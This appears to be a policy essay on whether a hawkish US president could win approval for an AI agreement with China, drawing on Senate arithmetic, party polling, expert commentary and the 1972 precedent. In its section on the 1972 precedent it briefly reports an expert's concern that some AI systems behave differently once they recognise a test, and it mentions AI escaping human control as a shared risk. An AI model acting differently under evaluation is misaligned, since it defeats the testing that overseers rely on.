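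| Moderate China hawk | Would sign | Would offer limits if the race looked dangerous enough; few critics in own party | Best chance of approval, with small concessions to senators |
| Hard-liner | Might sign, because a channel is useful even in a race | Would not offer limits; might accept China's and then cheat | Could win the votes but would not want to |
| Dealmaker without a hawkish reputation | Would sign | Would sign at the right price; voters would learn little from it | Would have to buy endorsements from hawks |
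| Dove | Would sign | Would sign readily; a hawkish successor could cancel it | Would need many votes from the other party and pay heavily for them |

The type of president matters most for a treaty and hardly at all for an incident channel. Between these two are agreements to exchange testing methods and agreements to limit what companies may build, which are much harder to reach. A moderate hawk who thinks regulation is harmful might agree to exchange testing methods but refuse the limits, as Trump in effect did in 2026.

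The entry for doves covers two kinds. In Schultz's model, a soft-line dove makes an offer at once, while a moderate dove first shows that he is not acting out of weakness. Biden limited chip sales two years before his agreement with Xi on nuclear weapons, which is the order the model predicts for a moderate dove. But he had other reasons for the limits, including China's military use of the technology.

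### The votes in the Senate

A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators are present. Before the elections of November 2026, Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats, with the independents who sit with them, held 47. The elections were for 35 seats, 22 held by Republicans and 13 by Democrats. Republicans would have had only 66 seats if they had won all 35, and Democrats would have needed to win 20 of the 22 Republican seats, without losing any of their own, to reach 67. Any treaty that reaches the new Senate in 2027 will therefore need votes from both parties.

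A Democratic president's chances of getting a treaty through the Senate depend on Republican votes at almost any number of seats Democrats are likely to hold. The table assumes every Democrat votes for the treaty.

| Democratic seats | Republican votes needed | Share of Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 20 of 53 | 38% |
| 50 | 17 of 50 | 34% |
| 53 | 14 of 47 | 30% |

Obama won the votes of 32% of Senate Republicans for New START. A Democrat who did equally well with an AI treaty would be within a few votes of the two-thirds majority that treaties need in the Senate, and any senator who could supply those votes could demand concessions in return.

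A Republican president would have an easier time getting a treaty through the Senate. At least 88% of Republican senators voted for each arms control agreement that a Republican president signed. If 88% did so again in an evenly divided Senate, the president would start with 44 votes, and support from only half the Democrats would bring the total to 69. But most of those agreements date from before the parties moved so far apart, and none was with China, so 88% may be too optimistic for a president whom Republican hawks already accuse of being soft.

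An executive agreement avoids the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs, but an agreement that restricts private companies might still require a new law. Ending Senate debate on a bill usually takes 60 votes. The companies could also lobby against the bill, and the Senate's rules would give them more than one chance to stop it.

### What voters in each party say

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) is the closest there is to a poll on an AI agreement with China. The group, which campaigns for AI safeguards, surveyed 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May. It told them that Trump could force China to "agree to American rules" on AI, and that these rules would stop terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, keep AI from ever controlling nuclear weapons, and ensure that America sets the global standard. In response, 47% strongly supported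 negotiating such an agreement, 30% somewhat supported it, 9% opposed it, and 14% were unsure.

The question describes an agreement in which China makes all the concessions. It also names Trump, and only Republicans were asked. A better test of the hawk's advantage would describe an agreement that binds both countries and randomly name a hawk or a dove as the president who signed it.

Other polls ask members of both parties about China or about AI, but not about an AI agreement with China. *Americans favor cooperation with China despite Washington's tougher approach* (Collitt, Jao and Tsai, 2026) found that Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to want closer work with China's government on issues affecting both countries. The parties look further apart in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026), which reports a July survey that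 asked Americans to choose between friendly cooperation with China and limiting its power. Overall, 57% preferred cooperation and 40% preferred limits. *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026) reports the same survey's results on AI rules.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US should work more closely with China's government on shared issues | 65% | 63% | Collitt and colleagues |
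| The US should cooperate with China, not limit its power | 72% of liberals, 64% of others | 57% of those outside the MAGA movement; 63% of MAGA supporters chose limits | Kafura |
| China is an enemy | 14% | 44% | Axios |
| The US does not regulate AI enough | 60% | 45% | El Baz and Bach |
| Trump should negotiate American AI rules with China | Not asked | 77% | Americans for Responsible Innovation |

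In the July survey, 61% of Republicans were supporters of the MAGA movement, named after Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again". These are the voters whom a hawk has to reassure, and they remained more hostile to China than Trump was. Only 40% of them wanted more AI regulation, compared with 54% of other Republicans. An agreement with China to limit AI would therefore combine two things that many of them dislike, cooperation with China and regulation of AI. They might accept both from Trump, but perhaps out of loyalty to him rather than because a hawk's change of mind persuaded them.

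People's answers about AI safety and the race with China depend on whether the pollster makes them choose between the two. Claims Journal reports that in a September poll of 1,202 adults, 81% put safety before innovation and 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important, so many people must have said both. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when voters had to choose in April, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, though Republicans were less willing than Democrats to accept that trade-off.

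A later survey for the Brookings Institution and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found a similar division over arms control. EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that most Democrats called cooperation on shared challenges such as arms control and climate change a very important goal, while Republicans wanted the United States to stay stronger than China. A president could present an AI limit to Republicans as a way to preserve an American lead, but China would have little reason to accept an agreement on those terms.

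### The argument over Trump

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon director of AI strategy, makes the case for Trump in the Townhall article *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. He went to Beijing as a sceptic of broad cooperation and came back recommending a "competition floor", under which the United States would compete as hard as it could on chips, models and market share, while the two governments cooperated only against the use of AI as a weapon and AI that escapes human control. Beall writes that every Chinese adviser he met complained about American export controls and then asked to talk about managing risks, which he takes as a sign that pressure works.

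Beall's argument depends more on leverage than on reputation. He writes that Biden's 2024 talks in Geneva produced nothing "because there was no leverage". That is hard to accept, since Biden had by then been restricting sales of advanced chips for a year and a half, and he reached his agreement with Xi on nuclear weapons six months later. Beall also assumed that export controls would tighten, but Trump had already approved sales of the H200. If leverage is what matters, a dove with strict export controls could be as well placed to reach an agreement as a hawk who relaxes them.

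Cole Salvador of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, is more enthusiastic. In *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*, Salvador (2026) argues that technical checks could replace "blind trust" in China, though he doesn't say what the checks would be. He also warns that an agreement could threaten innovation if it put undue burdens on American companies. He cites the 77% from the May poll as evidence that the guardrails are overwhelmingly popular among Americans, but the poll surveyed only Republican voters, as its sponsor correctly reported (Rocco, *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*).

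Salvador's article is mild evidence for the thesis. It praises collaboration with China as typical of Trump's insight and suggests that he might win the Nobel Peace Prize for it. A think tank from Trump's movement would probably have been less generous to a Democrat who returned from Beijing with the same vague promise.

The opposing case is that Trump wants a deal too much. In *Winning the Competition, Not the Negotiation*, an essay for the Ronald Reagan Institute, Sobolik argues that Trump believes in a deal that benefits both countries, while Xi is trying to win a new cold war. Sobolik thinks the 2025 tariffs gave Trump real leverage because China depends heavily on exports. But China responded by restricting rare earths, which Trump had not prepared for. Sobolik also says that Trump threatened a 50% tariff on any country that gave Iran military aid, then dropped the threat when evidence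 emerged that China was doing so. Sobolik thinks chasing a deal gives Beijing time to catch up.

Sobolik is writing about trade and chips, and he doesn't object to an incident channel or to talks on AI safety. His argument bears on Beall's if China asks for advanced chips in return for accepting limits on AI. A president who is eager to sign may agree, and the chips would speed up the Chinese programme that the limits are meant to restrain. Beall would refuse that trade too, and he and Sobolik disagree mainly about whether Trump would refuse it.

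Some of the public shared Sobolik's doubts. After the May summit, 28% of Americans thought Xi had gained more from the talks and 11% thought Trump had, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans Dislike China, Waver on Whether To Help Taiwan*. Under the "Nixon goes to China" thesis, voters are supposed to trust a hawkish president not to lose a negotiation.

In Clare's theory of bargaining, a government concedes more to a leader it prefers to the likely successor. Xi can't keep Trump in office, because Trump cannot run again, but he might still offer Trump good terms if he expects a tougher president in 2029 and wants to settle what he can beforehand. If Xi expects a successor who wants AI limits more than Trump does, he has a reason to wait.

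### Xi as a partner

Goldfien expects peace to come most easily when a hawk who leads a democracy faces a dove who leads an autocracy. Xi is an autocrat, and in 2018 China removed the term limits that would have forced him to step down. It is harder to call him a dove, because China built military bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea in his first years in power, and he has never ruled out taking Taiwan by force. He told Trump in May that the two countries should be "partners, not rivals", but hawks as well as doves say such things at summits.

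Xi also lacks the popularity with Americans that helped Gorbachev. In YouGov's May survey, *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), 16% viewed Xi favourably and 44% unfavourably. Mattes and Weeks found that Americans respond better to a gesture from a foreign dove, so an American president who signed with Xi would benefit less from the other leader's image than Reagan did.

Xi may want limits on AI without being a dove in general. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists, Lizzi Lee writes that Chinese officials first treated Mythos as American hype. They then began to fear that American companies would develop powerful tools for cyberattacks, deny them to China and leave its networks exposed. That fear gives Beijing a reason to support both rules on misuse and a crisis communication channel. But Lee adds that Beijing also sees AI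 agents as a chance to leap ahead, and she expects it to pursue rules and faster development together.

Xi faces hawks too. Lee describes Chinese security officials who distrust American chips and oppose relying on them, while Chinese AI companies want the computing power. In Goldfien's theory, such officials are too well informed to need a hawk's reassurance. The theory gives less guidance on what happens when they control the purchases a deal depends on. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), thinks Chinese officials need a "green light from the top" before they can talk seriously. If he is right, Xi's personal involvement matters more than his reputation.

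Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes China as willing to discuss AI safety and stable supply chains, but unlikely to accept chips that come with American conditions, such as passing them through the United States for testing and paying its government a share of the revenue. The article calls chips the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks, and predicts gradual negotiations over particular issues. It is not a government offer, but scholars at a leading Chinese university seldom stray far from official policy on such a subject.

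Those scholars also noticed Bessent's plan to put American "best practices" and "values" into AI rules and spread them worldwide, which they read as a contest over who sets the norms. The agreement that 77% of Republicans supported in May, in which China accepts American rules, is therefore close to the one China has most reason to refuse. In its own statements, China stresses equality. Its foreign ministry said in May that the two countries, as major AI powers, should promote both the development and the governance of the technology.

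### After 2028

Trump's successor will take office in January 2029. Labelling possible candidates as hawks or doves now, based on what they have said and done, avoids the temptation to call someone a hawk only after a deal succeeds.

- Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, has been a critic of China for most of his career, and Beijing put sanctions on him in 2020. After the May summit he said it would be "dumb" to sell China technology that it could copy and use to overtake the United States, according to Fudan University. That makes him a hawk, but a moderate and a hard-liner could both have said it.
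- JD Vance, the vice president, told a conference in Paris in February 2025 that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. He also warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. An AI limit with China would be against type for him on both subjects.
- Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, met Xi in Beijing in 2023 and signed a law in 2025 that makes large AI developers publish their safety plans. An AI agreement would surprise nobody, so voters would learn little from his support for it.

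The models imply that Vance's signature would be the most persuasive of the three and perhaps the least likely. These statements don't show what the candidates would do if an AI system caused a disaster or if China offered strict inspections. Candidates also change positions during a campaign, and Democrats may attack the Republican record on China from the right, as Senator Warren's staff did in 2026.

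### How far 1972 is a guide

Nixon's trip to Beijing required no inspections, because the Shanghai Communiqué listed disagreements and stated intentions. The missile agreements he signed in Moscow three months later are a closer parallel to AI limits, but each side could count the other's missile silos in satellite images. Such images can also reveal a large data centre, but they don't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

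Testing the models is also difficult. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Brookings audience that some systems may behave differently once they recognise a test. He wants the two countries to exchange technical methods for dealing with this before they attempt a binding agreement. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said arms control was not the right framework for AI at this stage. China Daily reports him as saying that the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He thinks shared standards and guidelines are more realistic.

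Even the incident channel has such gaps. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. A hawk's reputation may help get an agreement past the Senate, but it can't help an official in Beijing judge whether a strange intrusion is an accident or an attack.

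Another difference is that Nixon and Brezhnev limited weapons their governments owned, while private companies own the most advanced AI in the United States. On 29 September 2026, four days after Xi left Washington, Trump announced that AI executives had agreed to outside safety assessments and stronger internal controls. The measures are voluntary, so Trump could not promise Xi that the companies would keep to them. Xi has more power over Chinese companies, but Americans would have to believe that he was using it to enforce an agreement.

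Private ownership makes an agreement harder but doesn't rule it out. In 1997, under Clinton, the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, although it opens private chemical plants to international inspectors. The main American chemical industry association supported the treaty, which suggests that industry endorsements, which the theory about hawks leaves out, can also matter. If the leading AI companies backed a limit, senators might worry less about its cost, and a dove would depend less on hawks for support. But these companies might also favour a limit because it would hold back their competitors, so senators would have to discount their advice, as voters discount a dove's.

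The common enemy is also different. In 1972 the American and Chinese governments both feared the Soviet Union. Bessent has proposed terrorists and criminals as the common enemy now, and said the talks should keep advanced AI models away from them. That threat can justify sharing warnings and guarding models against theft, but it gives neither government a reason to limit its own AI programme, even though each fears the other's.

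Nixon could also leave the hardest concession, recognising Beijing, for later, and Carter made it almost seven years after the trip. AI negotiators may not have that long. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3% on benchmark tests, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. A president who thinks the American lead makes China willing to negotiate has a reason to seek limits soon, but Xi has a reason to wait until the lead is gone.
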